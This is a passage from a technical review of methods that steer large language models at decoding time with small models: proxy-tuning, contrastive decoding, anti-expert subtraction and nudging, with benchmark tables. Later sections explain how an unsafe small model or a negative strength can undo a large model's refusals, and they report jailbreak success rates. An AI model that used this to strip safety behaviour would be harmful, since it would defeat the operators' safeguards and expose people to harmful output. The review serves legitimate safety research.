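| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% | 82% |
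| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% | 105% |

Liu and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closed an average of 88% of the gap between the untuned and chat versions of the 70B model, and 91% for the 13B model. These averages overstate the method's benefit because an untuned model barely follows instructions, so almost any chat model closes most of the gap. The 7B chat model alone closes about 76% of the 70B gap. Combining it with the untuned 70B model raised scores by 9 points in mathematics and by 3 to 6 points on the other tests with room to improve.

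Proxy-tuning beat direct tuning on truthfulness. At 70B, 92.3% of the proxy-tuned answers were true, compared with 85.8% after direct tuning and 60.0% before any tuning. At 13B, the figures were 90.5%, 87.3% and 56.9%. The proxy-tuned answers were informative slightly less often than the directly tuned ones, by 1.0 and 1.6 points, so declining more questions explains little of the difference in truthfulness.

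Liu and colleagues suggest that direct tuning overwrites some of a model's knowledge and that adding logits avoids this. But the 7B chat model alone also beat both large chat models at giving true and informative answers, so the proxy-tuned models may just answer the way it does. On the multiple-choice version of the same test, direct tuning did clearly better at both sizes.

Proxy-tuning worked less well for specialised skills. With a 7B model trained for Python programming, it closed only about 30% of the gap for the 70B model on two coding tests. In three of the four combinations of target model and test, the small programming model alone scored higher than the larger model it was steering. Liu and colleagues suspect that larger-scale general pretraining adds little once a model has specialised.

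Training the small model for one task worked better. The proxy-tuned 70B model scored 62.7% on trivia questions and 53.9% on GSM8K, compared with 63.1% and 67.9% for a directly tuned 70B model. The math training data marked each final answer with four hash signs, a format the large model had never learned. More than 99.7% of the proxy-tuned answers used it, so the two small models can make a token likely even when the large model would almost never write it.

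### Which tokens changed most

To see where the small pair had the most influence, Liu and colleagues measured how much more probable each chosen token was under the proxy-tuned 13B model than under the untuned one. In the equations of its GSM8K answers, the probability rose by an average of 0.131 for tokens to the left of the equals sign and 0.056 for tokens to the right. They conclude that proxy-tuning contributes more to setting up the reasoning than to stating facts. Part of the difference may arise simply because the untuned model probably already favors "13" after "16 − 3 =", which leaves little room for a gain.

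On TruthfulQA, the words that gained most mostly expressed style and stance, such as "There" in "There is no scientific", "common" in "is a common myth" and "provide" in "I cannot provide".

### Results with newer models

Since 2025, researchers have used the same sum to transfer reasoning ability, which is a harder test than transferring chat style. *RAST* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses small models that others had trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. It takes the change that this training made to the small models' logits and adds it to the logits of Qwen-2.5-32B. The table gives accuracy in percent.

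| Test | 32B untrained | With 1.5B pair | With 7B pair | With 14B pair | 14B trained, alone | 32B trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 68.6 | 73.7 | 79.0 | 80.7 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 12.5 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 14.4 | 27.6 |
| AMC | 52.5 | 54.7 | 58.4 | 65.2 | 58.7 | 69.6 |
| Minerva | 21.0 | 25.1 | 32.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 33.1 | 36.7 | 41.7 | 43.5 | 42.9 | 44.9 |
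| GSM8K | 93.1 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 95.3 | 94.6 | 95.7 |

With the 14B pair, the 32B model scored close to its directly trained version on most tests and beat the trained 14B model on all six. But 14B is not small relative to 32B, and the 1.5B pair recovered much less of the gain from direct training. Part of that shortfall may come from a mismatch between the prompts used in training and testing. The 7B pair also recovered more of the gain for a 14B target than for the 32B one on five of the six tests. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the transfer weakens when the difference in size is too large.

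The paper also offers a reason why the transfer works. When the untrained 32B model was given the directly trained model's answers token by token, its first choice matched the next token 95% of the time. The differences were mostly at words that start a check, a correction or a new approach. The small pair therefore has to change only a few token choices, and the large model can do the mathematics.

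ThinkLogit, a method from Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, steers Qwen2.5-32B with a 1.5B model trained to write long chains of reasoning. Over six tests of mathematics, science and programming, the large model averaged 35.0% alone, the small reasoning model 33.1% and the combination 42.5%. Since the combination beat both models, neither can account for the result alone. The combination closed 45% of the gap between the large model and a 32B model trained on 1,000 reasoning examples, and 30% of the gap to one trained on 800,000.

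A strength of 1 worked best, and the researchers kept it for every test and pair of models. Generation slowed from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens per second because their program ran the three models one after another. The same small pair also raised the MATH-500 scores of target models from other families, including Llama-3.3-70B.

The byte-level version also worked across model families. With a 1B OLMo2 pair, the untuned Llama-3.1-8B improved from 55.3% to 76.6% on GSM8K and from 27.8% to 59.5% on MMLU. The small tuned model alone scored 51.9% and 35.2%. The untuned model's MMLU score is close to chance, so much of that gain may come from learning how to answer.

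Other papers treat the sum as an established tool. *CoSteer* (2025) uses proxy-tuning as a baseline for personalised writing with Qwen and Llama models. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) extends the same ratio to flow models, which generate output by gradually transforming noise.

### Knowledge from one size, behavior from another

Mitchell and colleagues had published the same formula in October 2023 under the name emulated fine-tuning. They wanted to know what a model learns in pretraining, when it reads a large amount of text, and what it learns in the tuning that follows. Normally both stages happen in a model of one size. The formula separates them by taking the untuned logits from a model of one size and adding the difference that tuning made to the logits of a model of another size.

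In one of their examples, a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model answers with a place rather than a date, but names the wrong city. The large untuned model favors the right city but does not reliably give the kind of answer the user wants. Adding the small model's tuning to the large model's logits produces the right city.

They tested adding a small model's tuning to a large untuned model, which they call up-scaling, and adding a large model's tuning to a small untuned model, which they call down-scaling. The models came from the Llama-1, Llama-2 and Falcon families and ranged from 7 billion to 180 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged answers to 256 everyday prompts and 256 questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations.

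Up-scaling closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small and the large tuned model, while down-scaling improved helpfulness more. This supports the common view that knowledge comes mainly from pretraining and behavior from tuning, although up-scaling also made answers somewhat more helpful.

The accuracy scores depend on GPT-4's judgment. In a check of 100 answers, GPT-4 and human raters agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained any factual error. The researchers examined 30 of the disagreements closely and agreed with GPT-4 in 77% of them.

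Mitchell and colleagues also worried that the ratio between the large and small untuned models' probabilities could be large by accident, so they set it to 1 for tokens outside the small tuned model's most likely choices. This made little difference to factual errors, which fell from 0.300 per prompt to 0.289 at the mildest setting and rose to about 0.35 at two stricter ones.

### Scoring chunks instead of tokens

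*Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the small pair to choose between pieces of text that the large model has written. The search keeps W partial answers at a time.

1. The large model writes K continuations of each partial answer, every one L tokens long.
2. The small pair scores each extended answer by log p⁺ − log p⁻, added up over all its tokens.
3. The program keeps the W answers with the highest scores and repeats until they are complete. It returns the best one.

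The sentiment and summarising experiments used W = 4, K = 4 and L = 5. The method doesn't need the target's probabilities or a shared vocabulary, because the small models can process the sampled text with their own tokenizers. It can therefore steer a model that returns only text, if that model can continue a partial answer.

It also limits the small pair's influence. The search can pick a token only if the large model samples it, so with one partial answer, K continuations and chunks of one token, no token's probability can rise more than K-fold. In Setting B with K = 4, at least one of the four samples is "Sorry" 59% of the time, and the search then picks it. If the target gave "Sorry" a probability of 0.0001, 16 samples would raise it only to 0.0016. Proxy-tuning has no such limit, as the hash signs showed.

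On the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2.0, search with a 7B pair raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 34.4% to 37.9%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which returned only text, the rate rose from 16.0% to 20.1%. The small models' own win rates were only about 10%. Adding logits at every token, instead of searching, brought little or no improvement over the stronger targets.

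The search also did better at summarising Reddit posts. Adding logits did better at continuing film reviews in a positive tone, but only at a carefully chosen strength of 4. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a positive tone mostly requires changing single words, such as "hate" to "love", while a good summary depends on longer stretches of text.

### Does one strength suit every token?

The best strength was 4 for positive film reviews and 1 for ThinkLogit's reasoning tests. In *On Giant's Shoulders*, Fan, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue that no fixed strength suits a whole task, because even within one answer some tokens need the small model's specialised training and others need the large model's general knowledge.

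Their method, dynamic logits fusion, chooses α afresh at each token. It assumes that tuning would have moved the large model's distribution as far as it moved the small one's, and looks for the α that comes closest to this. With t as the output distribution at strength α, it minimises

[KL(t‖q) − KL(p⁺‖p⁻)]² + [KL(q‖t) − KL(p⁻‖p⁺)]²

The formula has two terms because the Kullback–Leibler divergence depends on which distribution comes first. In Setting B, the small-model divergence is 0.44 in both orders. A strength of 1 would give the target divergences of 0.50 and 0.48, which are slightly too large, so the method uses a strength of about 0.95. At that strength, "Sorry" opens 62% of replies.

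Fan and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-13B with small pairs of 7 billion and 1.1 billion parameters.

| Test | 13B untuned | Proxy-tuning, 7B pair | Dynamic, 7B pair | Proxy-tuning, 1.1B pair | Dynamic, 1.1B pair | 13B directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 6.9 | 37.7 | 39.3 | 16.9 | 18.3 | 47.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.1 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 31.5 | 37.1 | 61.9 |
| TriviaQA | 36.4 | 52.8 | 57.1 | 48.7 | 53.8 | 56.4 |
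| News summaries | 8.9 | 14.4 | 15.3 | 13.2 | 14.5 | 15.5 |
| MMLU | 51.3 | 56.2 | 57.2 | 39.9 | 48.3 | 57.9 |

The dynamic version beat proxy-tuning at a strength of 1 in every row, and Fan and colleagues report that it also beat fixed strengths of 0.5 and 1.5. The paper's headline claim, that it closes 96.4% of the gap to direct tuning with the 7B pair, is too high. That figure is the method's average score divided by the directly tuned model's, without subtracting the untuned model's score from either. The dynamic version closes 90% of the gap and proxy-tuning closes 81% when Liu and colleagues' measure is applied to the average scores.

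Choosing the strength at each token adds little time to proxy-tuning. On 1,000 examples with the 7B pair, proxy-tuning took 158 seconds and the dynamic version took 166. A directly tuned 13B model took 60 seconds.

A weak small model can worsen the target's performance. Proxy-tuning with the 1.1B pair lowered the target's TruthfulQA score by 15 points and its MMLU score by 11, which cancelled nearly all its gains elsewhere. The dynamic version reduced these losses but did not remove them. Its objective controls only how far the output moves, not whether the change is useful or harmful.

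### Where control lies

All these methods fail the swap test, because replacing the small pair changes the output distribution. In Ouyang and colleagues' experiments, the same target model scored 73.7%, 79.0% or 80.7% on MATH500, depending only on which small pair it was combined with.

The small pair determines the direction of the change, and the large model determines where the change starts. For any two tokens x and y, the tilted distribution gives

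t(x)/t(y) = [q(x)/q(y)] · [p⁺(x)/p⁻(x)] / [p⁺(y)/p⁻(y)]

In Setting B, the target prefers "Sure" to "Sorry" by 3.5 to 1. Tuning shifted the small model's odds ninefold towards "Sorry", so the combined system prefers "Sorry" by about 2.6 to 1. If the target had preferred "Sure" by 1,000 to 1, the combined system would still prefer "Sure" by about 111 to 1 with the same pair. A strong preference in the target can therefore outweigh a small shift from the pair, but a higher strength or a pair with more extreme training can overcome it.

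The direction can also combine two kinds of training. Mitchell and colleagues trained one small model to be helpful and another to be harmless, then combined their differences from the untuned model in varying proportions. Changing the proportions smoothly traded helpfulness against harmlessness, with no further training. Using a 70B target model instead of a 7B one produced better combinations of the two.

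The arithmetic works the same way whether training made the small model more careful or less. Zhao and colleagues found in January 2024 that an unsafe small model can undo a large model's refusals in this way. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues mention this use of logit arithmetic alongside the beneficial ones. It complicates the request by Liu and colleagues that companies share their models' output probabilities so that others can adapt the models. If a company shares the full probabilities, users can choose the small pair and therefore how the large model's behavior changes.

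## Subtracting a deliberately bad model

Proxy-tuning subtracts an ordinary small model from its tuned version, so that only the effect of tuning remains. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) used the same formula earlier, but subtracted a model trained on toxic text, called an anti-expert. Subtracting the anti-expert makes the combined system less likely to produce toxic text.

### An expert and an anti-expert

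Let b(x) be the anti-expert's probability for token x, and p⁺(x) that of the expert, a model trained on text of the wanted kind. DExperts samples from a distribution proportional to

q(x) · (p⁺(x)/b(x))^α

Before combining the models, the program keeps only the target's most likely tokens, which together hold 90% of the probability. The small models can therefore re-rank these tokens but cannot add others.

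The main target was GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. The expert and anti-expert were also GPT-2 models, tested in three sizes. The expert was trained on online comments that human annotators had marked as non-toxic, and the anti-expert on comments they had marked as toxic. With α set to 2, each system wrote 25 short continuations of each of 10,000 harmless prompts, and an automatic classifier, Perspective API, scored them for toxicity. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is according to a larger model, so lower perplexity suggests more fluent writing.

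| System | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity | Variety of three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 46.4% | 40.6 | 0.86 |
| Target with anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 | 0.73 |
| Target with 124M pair | 11.8% | 38.2 | 0.83 |
| Target with 355M pair | 12.5% | 32.5 | 0.84 |
| Target with 774M pair | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.84 |

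The expert alone was barely less toxic than the target, so most of the improvement came from the contrast between the two small models. A pair one sixth of the target's size reduced toxicity as much as a pair the same size as the target, though the resulting text was less fluent.

Human raters saw a smaller benefit. They judged the system less toxic than GPT-2 10% more often than they judged it more toxic, and rated the two equally fluent. The raters compared single continuations, whereas the table counts a prompt if any of its 25 continuations was toxic. Liu and colleagues warn that automatic classifiers overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minorities.

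The 774M pair also steered GPT-3 Ada through OpenAI's interface, which returned only the 100 most likely tokens. The share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 51.5% to 11.1%. OpenAI had not published Ada's size, so this test is better evidence that the pair can steer a closed model than that it can steer a larger one.

### Avoiding is not the same as preferring

The anti-expert-only version uses the target as its own expert, which gives q(x) · (q(x)/b(x))^α. It still removed much of the toxicity, but perplexity doubled and the text became less varied. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a less effective contrast. The anti-expert had learned the style of online comments as well as their toxicity, and subtracting it penalises both. In the full method, the expert learned from the same kind of comments, so the shared style largely cancels.

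A second experiment tested whether avoiding one tone produces the opposite one. The researchers trained one model on positive film reviews and another on negative ones. On neutral prompts, GPT-2 alone wrote positive continuations 50% of the time. Subtracting the negative model raised this to 61%, and using both models raised it to 94%. On prompts that GPT-2 had always continued negatively, subtracting the negative model produced positive continuations 4% of the time, and using both models produced them 36% of the time. The researchers used a strength of 3.2 with both models and 2 with the negative model alone, so strength may explain part of the difference.

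The toy settings show why subtraction gives so little direction. The compliant target of Setting B gives probabilities of 0.20 to "Sorry", 0.70 to "Sure" and 0.10 to "Well". The anti-expert, a model trained towards harmful answers, gives them 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10. Subtracting it at a strength of 2 produces 0.56, 0.37 and 0.07. "Sure" loses almost half its probability, and "Sorry" gains it. But because the anti-expert gives "Sorry" and "Well" equal probability, it doesn't affect which of the two ends up more likely. If the target's probabilities for those two words were swapped, "Well" would rise to 0.56 instead.

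### Subtracting a model that is merely weak

Contrastive decoding needs no specially trained model. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, subtracted an ordinary small model, the "amateur", from a large one of the same family, for example OPT-125M from OPT-13B. Small models repeat themselves and wander off topic more than large ones do, so the difference between the two should favor better text. Each token's score is

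log q(x) − log b(x)

where b is now the amateur. The program searches for the continuation with the highest total score.

Choosing words by this score alone can produce nonsense, because the ratio of two tiny probabilities can be huge. The next table follows an example in the paper but uses invented numbers. A text has already named Hawaii as someone's birthplace, and the next sentence has reached the words "was born in".

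| Next token | Large model | Small model | Ratio | Passes the cutoff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | 0.8000 | 0.950000 | 0.84 | yes |
| 1961 | 0.1999 | 0.049999 | 4 | yes |
| NetMessage | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 100 | no |

Without a cutoff, the meaningless token "NetMessage" would easily have the highest ratio. The plausibility cutoff keeps only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability under the large model, which is 0.08 here. Of the two remaining tokens, "1961" has the higher ratio, and it adds a fact instead of repeating one.

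The cutoff also keeps the right ending when the choice is easy. After the word fragment "unic", both models give the ending of "unicorn" a probability of about 0.99, so its score is close to zero and many bad endings score higher. But none of the bad endings has a probability as high as a tenth of 0.99, so the right ending is the only candidate left.

Removing the cutoff lowered a score for similarity to human text from 0.92 to 0.01. With the cutoff in place, human raters judging coherence preferred contrastive decoding to ordinary sampling 2.6 times as often as the reverse. For fluency, they preferred it 1.4 times as often.

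Subtraction works best when the subtracted model makes the same kinds of mistakes as the large one. Text improved as the subtracted model got smaller, but a table of three-word sequences worked less well because its mistakes did not resemble the large model's. Subtracting a small model trained to summarise made summaries worse, because the tokens it rated most likely were mostly good ones.

Subtracting a deliberately bad model may therefore work better than subtracting a merely weak one when weakness alone is a poor guide to what to avoid, as with factual questions. Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *DHI*, compared the two approaches on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Llama-2-70B-Chat averaged 42.2 across three scores, both on its own and with the 7B chat model subtracted. Their own method, which subtracts a 7B model trained to avoid correct answers, averaged 53.2. They also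 argue that an anti-expert trained on a few kinds of error protects only against those kinds.

### Good tokens that the bad model also likes

A bad model still gets most words right, and subtracting it penalises those correct predictions too. *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) calls one result of this "obvious blindness". In its example, the clues in a question point to "Bees", and both models find that answer. The large model also gives some probability to "Invertebrates", while the small one gives it almost none. Suppose the large model gives the two answers 0.50 and 0.10, and the small one gives them 0.50 and 0.001. Both answers pass the cutoff, and "Invertebrates" wins because its large-model probability is 100 times its small-model probability, while for "Bees" the two are equal. A stricter cutoff would remove "Invertebrates" but also make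 the text less varied.

One explanation treats contrastive decoding as extrapolation. If a token's logit changes linearly with the logarithm of model size, subtracting a scaled-down copy of the small model's logits from the large model's gives the logits of a much larger, hypothetical model. With models of 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and the small model's logits halved, the hypothetical model has about 680 billion parameters. The extrapolation fails when a token's logit should level off as models grow, as it should for "Invertebrates". It also extends any other difference between the models, so if the small model were trained on different text, subtracting its logits would push the output away from the patterns in that text, good or bad.

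The damage can be severe when the subtracted model differs from the target only on harmful requests. In *CARE*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) subtracted a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without its safeguards from the original. As the strength of the subtraction rose from 0 to 1, harmful responses fell from 12.28% to 6.55%, but the quality score of answers that had needed no correction fell from 64.5 to nearly 0.

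Their formula probably explains much of this collapse. It is proportional to q(x)/b(x)^α and lacks the extra copy of the target that DExperts includes. With that copy, the target's distribution stays unchanged where the two models agree. Without it, the formula reduces to q(x)^(1−α) where they agree, which is the same as raising the temperature to 1/(1−α). Setting α to 0.5 doubles the temperature, and setting it to 1 makes every token equally likely. Some of the apparent safety gain may come from text too garbled to be harmful.

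Subtracting only when needed avoided most of the loss in quality. In CARE, a separate guard model checks the text as the target writes it. If the guard finds something unsafe, the program deletes the last 40 tokens and the target rewrites them with the subtraction switched on. At full strength, this reduced harmful responses to 4.57% and kept quality at 49.6. Having the model write a short criticism of its own answer before trying again produced about the same rate of harmful responses, 4.53%, with higher quality, 56.0.

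### SafeInfer

*SafeInfer* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2024) combines subtraction with a change inside the target model. It first adds a vector, computed from examples of safe answers to harmful questions, to the target's internal state. It then subtracts a model fine-tuned on harmful answers.

SafeInfer's harmful model has the same architecture as the target, so for Llama-2-7B-chat it also has 7 billion parameters. SafeInfer therefore provides evidence about subtracting a harmful model, but not about whether a small model can steer a large one.

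The second phase uses an operation called a union, from Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*. The union takes the higher of the two models' probabilities for each token. SafeInfer subtracts this union, multiplied by λ, from the target. Under the rules of Dekoninck and colleagues, which add weighted log probabilities and divide by the sum of the weights, the result is proportional to

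q(x) · min(1, q(x)/b(x))^(λ/(1−λ))

Tokens lose weight only if the harmful model gives them a higher probability than the target model does. The rest keep their relative probabilities, which avoids the problem with the formula in CARE. But SafeInfer sets λ to 0.99, so the exponent is 99. In Setting A, subtracting the harm-trained model would nearly eliminate "Sure" and leave 0.875 for "Sorry" and 0.125 for "Well". If the harmful model gave "Well" a probability of 0.12 instead of 0.10, the subtraction would nearly eliminate this harmless word too.

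The next table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer, as judged by GPT-4.

| Test | Llama 2 alone | Subtraction only | SafeInfer | Mistral alone | Subtraction only | SafeInfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DangerousQA | 12.5 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 69.5 | 30.5 | 29.5 |
| AdvBench | 20.0 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 65.0 | 22.3 | 21.5 |
| HEx-PHI | 49.1 | 5.5 | 3.6 | 59.1 | 36.4 | 34.6 |
| NicheHazardQA | 31.6 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 52.1 | 35.0 | 27.0 |
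| TechHazardQA | 43.0 | 8.9 | 6.1 | 72.4 | 50.6 | 48.3 |
| HarmEval | 21.6 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 35.1 | 34.6 | 29.1 |

Most of the reduction came from subtraction. On Llama 2, it lowered the average from 30% to 4%, and the first phase lowered it by only about one more point. The HarmEval row is weaker evidence because the researchers also used HarmEval to build the harmful model and the safe examples.

Mistral still gave unsafe answers to about a third of the requests. The original model already complied with most of them, so a harmful version may have differed too little from it for subtraction to remove much.

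Ordinary ability hardly changed. MMLU scores fell from 46.9% to 46.5% for Llama 2 and from 62.0% to 61.6% for Mistral, and GSM8K scores fell by less than half a point. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 17.8% to 20.1% for Llama 2 and stayed at 5.2% for Mistral. However, these tests mostly use multiple-choice or short answers, and the damage in CARE was to the quality of open-ended answers.

### How contrastive methods compare in 2026

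*A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, April 2026) tested eight methods on the same four models. Two of the methods are contrastive, and both subtract predictions that come from the target itself rather than from a separately trained anti-expert. ROSE gets these predictions by running the target a second time with a prompt that asks for bad behavior, while DoLa takes them from the target's earlier layers. The table shows each model's scores before and after adding ROSE.

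| Measure | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, % | 67.5 → 82.5 | 98.5 → 99.0 | 90.5 → 83.0 | 88.0 → 70.0 |
| TruthfulQA, % correct | 48.7 → 56.1 | 31.5 → 34.8 | 30.7 → 44.8 | 41.1 → 53.1 |
| BBQ (social bias), % correct | 86.7 → 67.7 | 46.1 → 42.2 | 83.7 → 68.6 | 94.8 → 86.7 |
| MT-Bench, conversation, out of 10 | 8.2 → 7.2 | 7.0 → 6.7 | 7.5 → 7.8 | 9.0 → 8.3 |
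| MMLU, % correct | 55.6 → 52.4 | 23.7 → 22.3 | 45.4 → 28.5 | 63.8 → 48.8 |
| Success of GCG jailbreaks, % | 78.0 → 18.0 | 39.5 → 30.5 | 58.0 → 14.0 | not tested |

ROSE made every model more truthful, and it made the three smaller models more resistant to GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. But the attacks were not designed against ROSE, so an attacker who knew about it might do better. ROSE also lowered scores on social bias and general knowledge for every model, and raised the time per answer on Llama 2 from 8.6 to 19.3 seconds. DoLa had little effect on refusals, knowledge or jailbreaks.

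The two Llama 3.1 models refused fewer harmful requests with ROSE than without it. Si and colleagues suspect that it is hard to prompt these models into unsafe answers. If the "bad" copy still refuses, subtracting it makes refusals less likely. Suppose the target opens with "Sorry" 70% of the time, as in Setting A, while the supposedly bad copy gives "Sorry" 90% and the other two options 5% each. "Sorry" then falls to 35% under the anti-expert formula at a strength of 1. The study detected refusals by matching stock phrases, so it may also have missed some that were worded differently.

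For safety alone, the standard Llama 2 safety prompt worked better than ROSE, raising refusals more on all four models without a second run of the model. However, Mistral refused 23% of harmless requests with the safety prompt, compared with 12% with ROSE.

### The sign and the strength

Subtraction fails the swap test as proxy-tuning does, since a different anti-expert gives a different output. Here, though, the operator can also reverse the effect without replacing any model, by making the strength negative. Using the same two models trained on film reviews, Liu and colleagues got positive continuations of neutral prompts 94% of the time at a strength of 3.2 and 4% of the time at −3.2. They acknowledge that the method could be used to generate hateful text.

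With an anti-expert alone, a strength of −1 cancels the target and leaves the anti-expert's distribution. At −2, the compliant target and harm-trained model from the earlier example together open with "Sure" 86% of the time, more often than either does alone. An operator who uses subtraction for safety must therefore protect the strength setting as well as the harmful model. A stolen toxic model of 124 million parameters could do little by itself, but SafeInfer's harmful model is as large as its target and could answer harmful requests on its own.

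## A small model that writes the opening or a few key words

In Weak-to-Strong Decoding and Nudging, a small tuned model writes part of the answer and a large untuned model writes the rest. The large model uses its ordinary probabilities, so the small model influences it only through the words already in the answer. In proxy-tuning and contrastive decoding, small models instead change the probability of every token and write none of the text.

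### A drafted opening

Weak-to-Strong Decoding (June 2025) has a small preference-aligned model draft the opening of an answer, and the large model continues from there. The method is based on the observation that when untuned models struggle to produce an answer people would prefer, most of the difficulty is at the beginning.

The large model computes the probability of each token the small model drafts, and the program smooths these probabilities because they fluctuate from token to token. Once the smoothed probability is high enough, the large model takes over and finishes the answer alone. It can therefore cut the opening short, but it doesn't replace individual words as it would under a verification rule.

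The drafting model, Pilot-3B, has 3 billion parameters. Its developers trained it by direct preference optimization on 31,398 general prompts. Several instruction-tuned models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, generated answers to each prompt, and a reward model selected the better and worse ones. The main target models were the untuned Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-27B, which are 9 to 23 times as large as Pilot-3B.

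The small model often writes more than a polite opening phrase. In a sample of 100 answers completed by Llama-3-70B, the large model took over 57 after the small model had begun a detailed answer, and 33 while the small model was still analyzing the question. The large model took over earlier on mathematics and coding.

The developers also tested the system with different drafts. On the everyday instructions of AlpacaEval 2, it scored highest with Pilot-3B as the draft, lower with the ordinary Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and lowest with no draft. On GSM8K, all three versions scored about the same. The small model therefore affected the judge's ratings but had little effect on the arithmetic. In an extreme case, Pilot-3B alone solved 77.3% of the GSM8K problems and Gemma-2-2B alone solved 33.6%, but the combination solved only 39.1%.

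The published examples fit this pattern. When a user asked for help disabling someone else's phone, the system refused and suggested legal ways to settle the dispute. When a user asked for a 4,500-meter swimming workout, it wrote a well-organised plan with a warm-up, main set and cool-down, but the distances add up to only 4,100 meters.

The method costs almost nothing in speed. Time per token was between 0.84 and 1.03 times that of the large model alone.

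### Single words where the large model is unsure

*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) lets the small model contribute at any point in the answer, usually one word at a time. The paper uses "alignment" mainly to mean the ability to follow instructions.

1. The large untuned model computes its distribution for the next token.
2. If its most probable token reaches a threshold, the large model writes that token.
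3. If not, the small tuned model writes the next word.
4. If the small model would end the answer within 16 tokens, the program adds that whole ending and stops.

The small model writes whole words because the large model can continue a fragment into a different word. When the Llama 2 chat model supplied only "Sure", the large model often turned it into "Surely", which usually led to a worse answer.

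The threshold works because untuned models tend to be uncertain at the positions where tuning changes their output. Fei and colleagues compared untuned models with their tuned versions and looked for positions where the tuned model's first choice was not among the untuned model's top three. A threshold of 0.5 selected more than 80% of these positions but only 11% of all positions. In the main tests they used the values that gave the best results, which were 0.4 for Llama 2 and 0.3 for Gemma 2 and OLMo. Any threshold between 0.2 and 0.5 worked fairly well.

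The next table gives average accuracy over 11 tests of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge. The last column gives the small model's share of tokens on a separate set of open-ended instructions. The thresholds for Gemma 2 and OLMo were slightly higher on that set.

| Large and small model | Large untuned | Small tuned | Nudging | Large tuned | Small model's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70B and 7B | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 | 15.7% |
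| Gemma 2, 27B and 2B | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 | 5.5% |
| OLMo, 7B and 1B | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 | 17.9% |

With Gemma 2, nudging closed 93% of the gap between the large untuned and tuned models. As with proxy-tuning, this figure overstates the method's benefit, since the small tuned model alone closes 70% of the gap. Stronger evidence for nudging is that the combination scored higher on average than either of its models alone in all three model families. On a puzzle that asks for the last letters of several words, the two Gemma models scored 6.7% and 4.7% alone and 86.0% together.

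Most of the inserted words, such as "Great", "Here" or the "1." of a numbered list, set up the format or led into the next step. The large model supplied most of the facts and reasoning. GPT-4o rated the nudged systems about as highly as the large tuned models on open-ended instructions, and rated them much safer than the large untuned models.

On 200 questions from each test, nudging averaged 5 to 10 points higher than proxy-tuning. The comparison somewhat favors nudging, because Fei and colleagues gave proxy-tuning only the 100 most probable tokens from each model. For Gemma 2, the last-letter puzzle also accounts for more than half of the difference in the averages, and proxy-tuning did slightly better on all three mathematics tests. Nudging takes much less computation, though. With an efficient implementation of nudging, Llama-2-70B kept 87% of its usual speed.

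### A confident model gets no help

Nudging uses the small model only when the large model is uncertain, so the small model doesn't intervene when the large one is confident but its output is wrong or harmful. Some other systems instead switch models when they detect signs of risk.

In Setting B, the untuned target gives "Sure" a probability of 0.70 as the first word of its reply to a harmful request, well above either threshold. Fei and colleagues always took the most probable token, so the reply would open with "Sure" every time, even though the small tuned model ranks "Sorry" highest. If the target instead gave "Sure" 0.38, "Sorry" 0.32 and "Well" 0.30, a threshold of 0.4 would let the small model choose the first word, and every reply would open with "Sorry". A modest change in the target's confidence therefore reverses the outcome. Proxy-tuning has no such jump, because the small pair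 always shifts the probabilities by the same ratio.

The safety ratings suggest that real untuned models are often unsure at the points that matter. In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found that harmful requests made models more uncertain than other requests did. But they warn that some tokens the model is sure of may still have large effects later.

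### How few positions need steering

Hu and colleagues tested how many positions need steering. Their system adjusts the large model's output only where the entropy of its next-token distribution exceeds a cutoff. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. At those positions, a second model, called a value model, estimates how much each candidate token would improve the answer, and the system shifts the candidates' logits accordingly.

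The best results usually came from steering between 20% and 80% of tokens. Steering more brought no further gain and sometimes made answers worse. With 20% to 40% of tokens steered, the untuned Qwen3 models matched or beat their instruction-tuned versions on most tests. These shares are well above the 5.5% that nudging needed with Gemma 2, and 80% is too high to call sparse. Hu and colleagues did not compare their method directly with nudging, saying they could not match its compute fairly.

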